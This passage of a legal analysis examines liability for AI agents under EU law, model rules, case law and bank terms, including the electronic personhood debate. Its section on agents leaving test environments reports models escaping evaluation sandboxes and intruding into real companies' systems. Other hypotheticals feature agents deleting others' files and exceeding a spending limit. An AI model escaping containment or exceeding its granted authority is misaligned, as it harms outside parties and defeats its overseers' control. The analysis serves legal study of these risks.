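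Politics outside the Council may have contributed to the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The announcement also followed a Paris summit where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (Digital Policy Alert).

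### An agent that deletes a family's files

Suppose a woman pays for an AI agent and asks it to free up space in a cloud folder that she shares with her brother's family. The agent permanently deletes fifteen years of the brother's photographs and scanned documents. The agent is new enough for the 2024 directive to apply.

| Route | Whom the brother can sue | What he must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The company that sells the agent, and the model's developer if the model was defective | The files were private, their loss cost him something, the agent was defective, and the defect caused the deletion |
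| Contract | Usually nobody, because his sister made the contract | His sister could claim for her own files by proving that the company broke the agreement |
| National fault liability | His sister or the company | The defendant was careless, and this caused a loss that national law compensates |

Product liability is his best route. The dispute will be over whether the agent was defective, because his sister did ask it to delete things. If she had asked it to sort the photographs by date, the deletion would be an obvious malfunction and the court would presume a defect. Instead, the brother has to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before it permanently deletes family photographs, which seems a fair expectation. A warning in the terms of service would not by itself make an unsafe agent safe. The company cannot pay the brother less because his sister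 gave careless instructions, but it might pay less if the court found him negligent for keeping no backup.

Even if he wins, he may not get much. Suppose a specialist can restore the documents for €900 but can't restore the photographs. The company owes him the €900. Photographs of his children have no market value, and he can recover something for the distress of losing them only if his country's law allows it. If he could download everything again for free, he might have no financial loss.

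He also cannot claim for any files that he used for work, even a spreadsheet that he used at home too. The directive is less strict about objects, so if a defective product destroys a laptop that he uses both for work and at home, he can claim for it.

He would have to rely on fault liability for the spreadsheet. To win against the company, he would have to show that it was careless, for instance by releasing the agent without testing how it handled shared folders. The directive's disclosure rules would not help him with that claim. The withdrawn proposal would not have given him access to the company's records either, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and tidying a family's folder is not a high-risk use. To win against his sister, he would have to show that a careful person would not have let an agent delete other people's files. She could reply that she trusted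 a well-reviewed product.

His sister's contract claim depends on national law and on what the company promised. The directive bans exclusions of liability only for claims made under the directive, so clauses that limit the company's liability may still limit her claim, subject to national consumer law.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic reported similar incidents, and on 18 September Google said that one of its Gemini models had reached the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares.

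These cases raise very different legal questions from the family's, because the victims were companies and the agents were still being tested. Suppose a developer's unreleased agent leaves its test environment and enters the systems of a software company in Lyon. The company spends €300,000 investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers, and loses €200,000 in sales while its service is down.

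The company cannot recover its losses under product liability law because it is not a natural person, its data are for professional use, and the directive does not cover lost sales. The developer could also prove that it had never put the agent on the market or into service. The directive defines putting a product into service as its first commercial use in the EU, and a test in California would not meet that definition. This defence would be weaker if the developer had been testing a model that was already on sale, but the company would still not be eligible to claim.

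Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel raised a related defence with Soares. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will, and Gori asked whether an AI developer need only say that it did not want this to happen, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent it. The directive's preamble describes the defence as applying when "a person other than themselves" took the product out of the manufacturing process. That wording covers a thief but not an AI agent, because the EU never made agents persons, so on a literal reading the developer cannot blame the agent's escape on the agent. This helps the victim only a little, since the developer can still argue that it never put the agent on the market.

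The intrusion could also harm private individuals, for example if the Lyon company stores people's family photographs and the agent deletes some of them. The owners are natural persons who have lost private data, but they face the same obstacle if they sue the developer of the unreleased agent. They might have a better claim against the Lyon company. Its online service is software and therefore a product, and a security weakness can make a product defective. If this weakness did, the company would owe the owners full compensation even though somebody else's agent exploited it. The company would then have to try to recover the money from the developer under national law. The directive could thus make the target of an intrusion strictly liable for damage that the intruding agent's developer would have to pay for only if someone proved it careless.

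The company usually has no contract with the developer. If it does, for example because it buys access to the developer's models, it would have to show that the contract covers unauthorised access to its systems and that the developer breached the contract. Such a contract may well not cover this, or may limit the developer's liability.

That leaves national fault liability, under which the company has to prove several things:

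- the developer was careless, for instance because it isolated the test badly or did not monitor it;
- this carelessness let the agent reach the company's systems;
- the intrusion caused the €500,000 loss;
- national law compensates that kind of loss, which is less certain for the €200,000 in sales than for the damaged servers.

By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim. If an agent enters the systems of companies in France, Germany and Poland, the same laboratory mistake could lead to three different legal outcomes.

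Carelessness is the hardest of these to prove, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and the developer may have used the best isolation methods known at the time and still have failed. This defence has become less convincing since July 2026. A developer might reasonably have failed to plan for an agent leaving a test if it had never heard of that happening, but after several public incidents, a developer that runs the same kind of test cannot easily say it had no warning. Public disclosure also tells the victim whose agent it was. If no developer made a statement, a company that found an unknown intruder in its systems might never find out who was responsible.

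The withdrawn proposal would have given the Lyon company only limited help. It covered companies and would have let a court presume that the developer's carelessness had led to the agent's behaviour. But the company would still have had to prove the carelessness, and it could have demanded the test records only if the agent counted as high-risk. A rule based on the liability experts' delegate idea would go further by treating the agent like an employee who broke into another company during a security exercise. In countries where principals are liable for their helpers' wrongs even when not at fault themselves, the employer's careful planning would not be a defence.

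### Calls for new rules in 2026

Members of the Parliament returned to the subject after these incidents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir in October that Voss, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection when companies' experiments go wrong. Soon after the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss and Benifei had already written to propose an updated version of the directive for a later package of digital laws, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*.

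Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, argues that the Act cannot fill the gap because fines punish a company without compensating its victims. Soares reports that critics also see unresolved problems in proving fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions. The Lyon company's case supports their concern.

The Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger, saying that if one explodes in someone's house, everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. According to Stanciuc, she wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Voss proposed an international inspection system for AI with mandatory testing, incident reports and liability requirements.

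Van Sparrentak's comparison with an exploding charger fits harm to the family better than harm to the software company. If an agent that someone has bought destroys private files, the 2024 directive already treats its maker much like the maker of the charger. The directive has no rule for an agent that damages another business while its maker is still testing it. Her demand that a new act cover testing is therefore more important than her analogy, and it goes beyond the 2022 proposal.

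According to Stanciuc, Altman has floated a similar idea, a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. So support for some kind of liability rule extends beyond the companies' critics, though a developer and a Green politician may want very different levels of compensation.

Opponents of new rules think the existing ones are enough. Síkela correctly told the Parliament that the AI Act and the 2024 directive already cover certain aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped steer the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, went further, saying that the EU already had a full rulebook in the Act. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. Her argument about competition deserves an answer, since small companies would also have to pay for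 insurance and lawyers. But the AI Act cannot replace a liability law because it does not provide compensation for victims.

A better argument for existing law relies on the national courts. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that, before the withdrawal, opponents said they knew of no case that current law failed to cover, and Voss replied that Europe had 27 different liability laws. The opponents were partly right, because fault liability does cover the Lyon company, which will win if it can prove that the developer was careless. The dispute is over who should bear the loss when the company cannot prove this, or when the developer was careful. Existing law leaves the loss with the victim, which may be acceptable to someone who thinks liability should depend on fault. It is harder to accept when the developer chose to run a dangerous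 test and the victim had no part in it.

Andrea Bertolini, the law professor who had criticised the liability experts' report in 2021, wrote a study that the Parliament published in July 2025. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* reported that he found current rules inadequate for complex, opaque and autonomous systems and asked the Commission to reconsider withdrawing its proposed directive. But Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reported that he found neither directive, including the withdrawn one, dealt fully with the risks of high-risk AI, and that he recommended a separate strict liability law for it.

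Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But Bertolini's study would apply it to high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them, and that definition depends mostly on a system's intended purpose. It would probably exclude an unreleased agent in a security test, as well as the agent that deleted the family's photographs. A law that made developers strictly liable for damage their agents do to outsiders during testing would fit the incidents of 2026 more closely. It could also be quite narrow, because it would apply only to the companies that run such tests and decide how well to isolate them.

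## Who is bound when an agent makes a contract or payment

The European Parliament warned in 2017 that machines able to choose their counterparts and negotiate terms would make traditional contract rules "inapplicable". AI agents now shop for people, so that warning can be checked against an ordinary purchase.

Suppose a traveller in Brussels asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon for about €300, and the agent uses her card to buy a non-refundable €900 ticket on the airline's website. The airline has done nothing wrong, and the traveller has spent €600 more than she wanted to. She cannot recover it under the 2024 product liability directive, which excludes pure economic loss, and the EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not apply to passenger transport. She therefore needs to know whether she has a contract with the airline and, if so, whether anyone else has to bear the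 €600.

### Tool, delegate or party

Under the tool framing, the agent's order is the traveller's order. She has a €900 contract with the airline, and her only recourse is a claim against the company that supplied the agent. This rule is simple and protects the airline, which received a completed order and a valid card.

*Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asks whether this stretches the idea of intention too far when an autonomous system sets the terms using its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. But the airline never sees the instructions, and if a contract depended on their precision, no seller could safely accept an order from software.

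The delegate view starts from the rules that would apply if a human assistant had bought the ticket. An assistant with a €300 budget has no actual authority to spend €900. The traveller is still bound if the assistant had apparent authority, meaning that the traveller's own conduct gave the airline reason to believe the assistant could spend that much. Handing over a card with no visible limit might well be enough. In the ordinary case, the delegate view therefore gives the same answer as the tool view. This lends some support to the American scholar Shawn Bayern, whom Kolt quotes as saying that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected action by algorithms.

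The two views differ when the airline can see the limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents carry verifiable proof of what their users have authorised, so that sellers have less need to rely on appearances. If the traveller's agent presented a signed authorisation for up to €350, the airline's system could refuse the €900 order. If it accepted the order anyway, the airline could hardly claim that the traveller had misled it. *Law at the Speed of AI* would make registration compulsory for agents that do anything of economic importance, and the register would record the responsible person and the scope of the agent's authority. That would help only if the record was specific, since an authority to "buy travel" would not have prevented this purchase.

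Under the personhood view, the agent could buy the ticket in its own name, with its own money, and resell it to the traveller. If she had agreed to pay only about €300, the agent's fund would lose the other €600. This is the best result for her, and it costs the airline nothing because the agent pays in advance. A hotel that bills after the stay would be at more risk, since the fund might be empty by then. However, a travel company could offer the same protection by buying the ticket itself and reselling it at the agreed price.

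### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

The Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers any computer system that can act without a human having to review or intervene, including systems whose output nobody can fully predict. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that led to it. The traveller therefore cannot escape the contract just by showing that she never saw the €900 fare.

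Article 7 covers attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The guide describes this as the person with the strongest link to the act. To identify that person, courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the example, that person is almost certainly the traveller, even though another company runs the agent on its own servers.

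The answer would be less clear if the airline supplied the agent. According to American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, autonomous purchases may first appear on merchants' own websites, through the merchants' agents. In that case, the airline would deploy the agent, control its settings and profit from the more expensive ticket, while the traveller used the agent to place an order. A court might reasonably conclude that the airline had in effect acted as both buyer and seller.

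In its guide, UNCITRAL calls automated systems tools "with no independent will or legal personality", and it avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to imply that a machine has a will. But it states that Article 7 of the Model Law does not displace agency law, and it separates attribution from liability. A country could therefore enact the Model Law and still let a court consider the limits of an agent's authority.

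Article 8 is an optional rule on unexpected actions. Some of those who prepared the Model Law thought it unnecessary and feared that it would interfere with national contract law, so each country can leave it out. Under this article, the airline may not rely on the agent's order if two conditions are met:

- the traveller could not reasonably have expected the agent to place it;
- the airline knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

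The traveller has a good argument on the first condition because the agent paid three times her price. The condition concerns this particular order, not the general possibility of error, so the airline would have a weak reply if it argued that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes.

She would probably fail on the second condition, because airlines sell €900 tickets every day and nothing about this order would look strange. The result would change if the agent had told the airline's chatbot about the €300 budget or presented the authorisation capped at €350. It would probably also change if the fare had been €90,000, because the airline should realise that nobody wants to pay that for an ordinary seat. Article 8 thus protects people from sellers who take advantage of an obvious mistake, but users remain bound by most ordinary mistakes.

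Even if she met both conditions, Article 8 would only stop the airline from relying on the order. Other law would determine how she got her money back. The airline's terms could exclude Article 8 if consumer law allowed it. The Model Law does not cover her claim against the agent's supplier.

### The European Law Institute's consumer rules

EU consumer law was written for people who read websites. For example, an online seller must make consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, usually through a clearly labelled button. Otherwise, the consumer is not bound by the order. This rule applies to flights. If an agent clicks the button, treating the click as the traveller's own satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, because no human saw the warning.

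The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for law reform, has tried to adapt consumer law to such purchases. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover both the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier and the contracts the consumer makes with other businesses through the assistant. The Commission and UNCITRAL followed the project as observers. Like the Model Law, the rules have no legal force of their own.

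The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises Article 6, under which the supplier must build in a step that lets the consumer confirm or object to a purchase, or must let the consumer opt out of such steps entirely. If the assistant had asked the traveller to confirm, she would probably have seen the price and refused. A chance to object is weaker protection, because she might be asleep when the notice arrives. The opt-out is for people who want the assistant to act alone, but it also leaves them most exposed to a mistake like this one.

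Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations. This appears to protect the traveller more than UNCITRAL's Article 8 does, because the summary mentions no requirement that the airline should have noticed the mistake. If she could not reasonably have expected a €900 ticket, she might not be bound.

The airline would then have an unsold seat through no fault of its own. It would lose €200 if it resold the seat for €700, and could lose the whole €900 if the seat stayed empty. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised the problem of fairness to traders whose customers use unpredictable assistants. The model rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let the airline recover its loss from the company that supplied the assistant. The supplier seems the right party to bear the loss, since it can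 improve the software and spread the cost over all its customers. But Tang also thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation.

Tang questioned whether treating assistants as "tools" really differs from agency theory, since many features of the rules resemble it. She has a point, because a rule that frees a consumer when an assistant goes too far works much like a limit on a human agent's authority.

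Other articles cover conflicts of interest and a supplier's duty to warn users about problematic traders. These would matter if the agent had chosen the €900 ticket because the airline paid the agent's supplier a commission. Dirk Staudenmayer, the official who had distanced the Commission from the liability experts' report, praised the project but warned that some provisions might impose overly rigid obligations.

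### What businesses can agree for themselves

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that businesses can put in their own agreements without waiting for legislation. The working draft of May 2026, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved, proposes three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The choice of definition matters because the parties can limit attribution for such outcomes.

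Suppose an employer's contract with a travel platform allows AI agents to book fares of up to €1,000. The employer limits its agent to €300, but the agent pays €900.

| Draft definition of an unexpected outcome | Is the €900 booking unexpected? |
|---|---|
| The action falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | No, because the contract allows fares of up to €1,000 |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected the action | Arguable, because the fare is normal for the platform but three times the employer's limit |
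| The action deviates from the parameters that the user set | Yes, because the employer set a limit of €300 |

The last definition protects the employer best, but it exposes the platform to a limit it may not be able to see. Both sides can check the first more easily, though it gives the employer a reason to negotiate a ceiling far below €1,000. The draft also lets the parties specify which systems they may use. Under one version, a company that uses any other system must compensate its partner for resulting losses and may lose the right to argue that an outcome was unexpected.

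### Quoine and Moffatt

Courts outside the EU have already had to decide who is responsible for what software does. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, both sides of the disputed trades were automated. In April 2017, a technical failure cut Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange off from outside price data, and its software began closing some customers' positions. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a fallback price when there was too little market data. The software sold ether to those customers for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

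Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. That argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but no human at B2C2 had been watching. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software had known or planned that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

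The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that they always did what their programmers had told them to do. The decision is therefore a poor guide to the traveller's case. Nobody programmed her agent to pay €900 for a €300 flight, and asking what the developers of its language model had in mind would settle very little. Lord Mance's question is easier to apply to her agent, because a court can ask it however the software works. But it would not help her, because a reasonable airline would not find a €900 fare absurd. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which courts would have looked for a user's state of mind in the design of the system and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

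*Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a mistake by the seller's software. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

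The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision concerned negligent information rather than contract formation, and it does not bind European courts. But it shows why a business cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its software. If the airline's chatbot had told the traveller's agent that the €900 ticket was refundable, the traveller would have a much better claim.

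### What banks tell their customers

A purchase also involves a payment, and the bank has its own contract with the traveller. Payment companies were slow to settle who should correct an agent's mistakes. According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's global head of merchant services, asked whether an agent could "hallucinate and buy something we didn't tell it to buy" and said it was unclear who would be responsible for fixing the mistake.

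As of September 2026, JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent responsible for its actions and errors if it misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". They also require agents to identify themselves as AI and allow the bank to block any agent at its discretion. The terms use the language of delegation, but their effect matches the tool view, because the limits of the agent's authority do not protect the customer.

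American payment rules are similarly strict about human helpers. A customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it generally bears the loss if that person overspends, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the payments. JPMorgan Chase's clause therefore treats an AI agent much as these rules treat a trusted relative. This is less fair than it looks, because the customer can ask a relative, but not an AI agent, to pay the money back.

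In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that for security reasons the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Other banks then changed their own terms. Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026) reported that customers of JPMorgan, Citibank, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens would be responsible for errors made by agents they authorised. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) linked the warnings to tighter rules on third-party access to accounts.

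These terms apply only between the bank and its customer. The traveller can still argue that she never had a valid contract with the airline, or sue the agent's supplier. Banks have some reason to refuse to bear the loss, since they neither chose the agent nor sold the ticket. But a bank could easily prevent such losses by giving the traveller a virtual card with a €350 limit. It would then decline the €900 payment before any dispute about authority arose.

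### European payment and consumer proposals

A European bank has less freedom to write such terms. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, it must normally refund a payment the customer did not authorise, and its contract with a consumer cannot remove this duty. A payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If the traveller approved the €900 payment on her phone without reading the amount, she authorised it. If the agent completed the payment alone with her login details, she could argue that she consented only to about €300. The bank could reply that she consented to whatever the agent did, or that sharing her details was grossly negligent, in which case she would bear the loss even if the payment was unauthorised.

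The Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal on a new payment services regulation in November 2025. The deal focuses heavily on fraud, for instance by making payment firms refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. An agent's mistake about a budget is a different problem, because nobody has deceived the customer.

On the consumer side, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. A companion directive would amend the EU's consumer rights rules. The Parliament and the governments have yet to take positions.

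The proposed Digital Fairness Act mainly targets manipulative interfaces, addictive design and similar practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. A ban on manipulative design might help the traveller if the airline's page had steered her agent towards the more expensive ticket, provided the ban covers tricks that work on software. If the agent simply chose badly, she would still need a rule on attribution like the one in the European Law Institute's Article 22.

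## Whether the personhood dispute caused the gaps

European law can leave a traveller with a €900 ticket she never wanted, and a company in Lyon with the cost of an intrusion by another company's agent. One explanation for these gaps is that the 2017 and 2018 dispute over a single sub-paragraph discredited the practical proposals around it and made machine autonomy an embarrassing subject for legislators, so Europe had few suitable rules when capable agents arrived.

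### Who makes the claim

Several people have argued parts of the claim that the personhood dispute caused today's gaps, but seldom all of it. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), the Bristol robotics professor Alan Winfield wrote that it was "a great shame" that most reports of the committee's vote led with personhood. He thought the code of ethics mattered most and that the proposed European agency was coming "not a moment too soon". Winfield had helped draft the British principles that treat robots as tools, and he opposed personhood himself, so he was not defending the idea. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* suggests that electronic persons caught everyone's attention because it is more fun to imagine murderous computers than to think about robot insurance.

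Pagallo came closest to the full claim. He wrote in 2018 that the resolution had made the debate "ideological", although he thought lawmakers should treat the status of AI systems in civil law as an empirical question. He also found it remarkable that the Commission mentioned neither electronic personhood nor any other kind of artificial agency when it announced its AI strategy that April. Alexander and colleagues describe an "unpopularity problem" in which official texts since 2017 have tended to warn against anthropomorphising AI.

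The claim that the dispute caused the gaps is most persuasive for the delegate position, which holds that companies should answer for an agent's mistakes as they do for an employee's. An official who argued for this would have had to describe the machine as something that acts. In 2018 that invited jokes about the human rights of vacuum cleaners, so talking about products was safer. The AI Act accordingly focuses on what a provider intends its system to do, liability under the 2024 directive depends on whether a product is defective, and no EU rule tests whether an agent did its job as well as a human helper would have.

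The practical proposals did not fade soon after the open letter of April 2018, as we would expect if the dispute had discredited them. The Commission kept liability reform on its agenda that month. In 2019 its experts recommended strict liability for some operators, and in 2020 the Parliament voted overwhelmingly for compulsory insurance. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, finds that every European initiative in this period still centred on liability law. He dates the shift away from that focus to the AI Act proposal of 2021, three years after the letter.

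Legislators did not avoid the subject of autonomy either. The word appears in the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and autonomy is one factor that can bring a model under the Act's strictest rules for models. Lawmakers left "agent" undefined, but Smith explains that they did so to keep the Act neutral between designs.

### What became of the 2017 proposals

What happened to each proposal is a more detailed test of whether the dispute caused the gaps. Besides the options in paragraph 59 and the European agency, the Parliament had wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording every transaction and the logic behind their decisions.

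| Proposal in 2017 | Present EU law | Evidence of why |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | None for AI agents in general | The Parliament kept the idea in 2020, but in 2022 the Commission left it to a later review |
| Compensation fund | None at EU level, though the 2024 directive allows national schemes | The Parliament itself rejected a publicly financed EU fund in 2020 |
| Limited liability for contributors | None, and the 2024 directive forbids caps on the claims it covers | Unclear, since the Parliament still wanted caps in 2020 |
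| Register linking each robot to its fund | An AI Act database of high-risk systems, with no link to compensation | Lawmakers adopted registration as a tool of safety supervision |
| Recording device | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The 2019 liability experts had recommended logging, and late technical standards delayed the duty |
| European agency | The AI Office, a part of the Commission that mainly supervises general-purpose models | Lawmakers needed a body to enforce the AI Act's rules on models |
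| Electronic personhood | None | The open letter and two expert groups opposed it or found it unnecessary, and the Parliament agreed in 2020 that it was not needed |

Lawmakers adopted most of the proposals for preventing harm in some form, but not most of those for compensating victims. Association with electronic personhood does not explain this pattern well. The proposal for a register came from the same paragraph as personhood, yet lawmakers adopted a version of it. They did not adopt compulsory insurance, even though car owners already know it and it was the most familiar proposal on the list.

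Bertolini calls the overall change a "great reversal". In 2017 the Parliament wanted binding law on liability and voluntary codes on ethics and oversight. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group turned the voluntary part into ethical guidelines, with requirements such as human oversight, robustness and transparency. The AI Act then made many of those requirements binding, but the EU never adopted the general liability rules. It is not obvious why a dispute about robot personhood would lead legislators to make rules on ethics and oversight binding while leaving out those on liability.

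Some traces of the dispute remain. In the key findings of his study for the Parliament, Bertolini writes that the 2019 experts proposed electronic personhood, when they had found it unnecessary. If a specialist can make that mistake, less expert readers may well associate liability reform with robot persons too. Bertolini considers much of the criticism "misplaced", because opponents attacked a claim about what robots are, while the Parliament had suggested personhood as a technical device, as it is for companies. Even so, he prefers strict liability and insurance.

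Brensing, who supports a legal status for AI, thinks electronic personhood failed because of practical worries about accountability, industry objections about legal uncertainty, and a lack of detail in the proposal. His account understates how much of the open letter was about human rights, but he has a point about the detail, since the Parliament never explained where an electronic person would get its money.

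### Other explanations for the gaps

The simplest alternative explanation for the gaps is timing. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the AI Act "was not written with agents in mind". When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, no accountancy firm could buy an agent that answered its mail and hired other agents. The Parliament had tried to look further ahead in 2017, when it asked for legislation on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", according to Pinsent Masons' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. AI agents arrived well within that period.

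But members were mostly imagining physical robots. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* criticises the 2017 report for this imbalance, because a robot's autonomy comes from its software, which may run in the cloud or in a remote jurisdiction. So even if the EU had enacted the whole 2017 list, it would probably still have had to rewrite the rules for software agents.

Timing explains less about the decisions lawmakers made once agents were on the market, because they no longer had to predict that agents would arrive. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would drop the liability directive, and in June 2026 lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

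The EU also has limited power over national private law, and member states have kept control of most of contract law and vicarious liability. This explains the traveller's problem well, because whether an agent's purchase binds its user depends largely on national contract law. It explains the Lyon company's problem less well, since the EU has had its own product liability rules since 1985 and could have adopted others with enough support.

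That support was missing. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that national governments showed little interest in the AI liability directive from the beginning, and that people questioned the need for it because the new product liability rules would cover software anyway. The Commission persisted for a while, and in July 2024 it sent the Parliament and the governments an updated version that increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI. It probably would not have done so if it had found the subject embarrassing since 2018.

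The AI Act fits badly with agents that pick their own tasks or escape before being sold because it originated in product safety law. Carlos Moedas was already listing machinery and product safety rules the day before the Parliament voted, 14 months before the open letter. This counts against the argument that the personhood dispute pushed the Commission towards safety law, on the reasoning that a robot that is not a person has to be a thing. Bertolini links the later decision to put safety duties first to the new Commission under Ursula von der Leyen, which took office in December 2019.

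Finally, the drive for simpler regulation helped to end the liability proposal. Bertolini quotes Henna Virkkunen, who defended the withdrawal in April 2025 by saying that the Commission had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them before presenting more. This drive does not explain why the original proposal was so modest that the Lyon company would still have had to prove carelessness.

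If the personhood dispute caused any of the gaps, it therefore most likely caused the missing delegate rule, but there is little evidence that it did. The liability experts recommended that rule the year after the open letter, in the same report that found electronic personhood unnecessary, so it was possible to support the rule without supporting personhood. The Commission left the rule out of its 2022 proposal. Officials may have disliked anything that sounded like robot agency, but businesses had also objected to strict liability as disproportionate, and governments wanted to protect their own fault rules. Either of the last two reasons would be enough to explain a cautious proposal.

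### Countries without the quarrel

The United States never had the personhood dispute and is no better prepared, which suggests that the dispute did not cause the gaps. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that American law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else. It also notes that when an advanced agent causes harm independently, a victim may struggle to show that any particular person or company was at fault. The European Parliament described this gap in 2017. Europe is now ahead on how AI is classified, because the 2024 directive expressly treats software as a product.

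Britain has a similar problem. Its 1987 product liability statute covers goods and electricity but does not mention software. The London law firm Clifford Chance, in *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, explains that responsibility becomes harder to assign the further a human decision is from the system's output, and doubts that the ordinary rules on agency and vicarious liability solve this. Singapore has no general strict liability statute for defective products, so victims there depend mainly on contract and negligence. Its leading case on automated trading, *Quoine*, offers little guidance on agents built on language models.

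Britain also shows that lawmakers can adopt insurance rules for autonomous machines without settling whether the machines should be legal persons. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act, which applies only to vehicles, became law three months after the open letter, while Britain was still in the EU.

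These comparisons cannot rule out that the personhood dispute had some effect in Europe, since the same gap can have different causes in different countries. But all of these legal systems inherited rules that base liability on a person's carelessness, a defective product or a broken contract. They all have difficulty with an agent that causes unexpected harm without any of the three, regardless of what their parliaments have said about robots.

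### American bans on AI personhood

Some American states have gone further than Europe and excluded AI from personhood by statute. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves the status of companies and municipalities that the state already recognised. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

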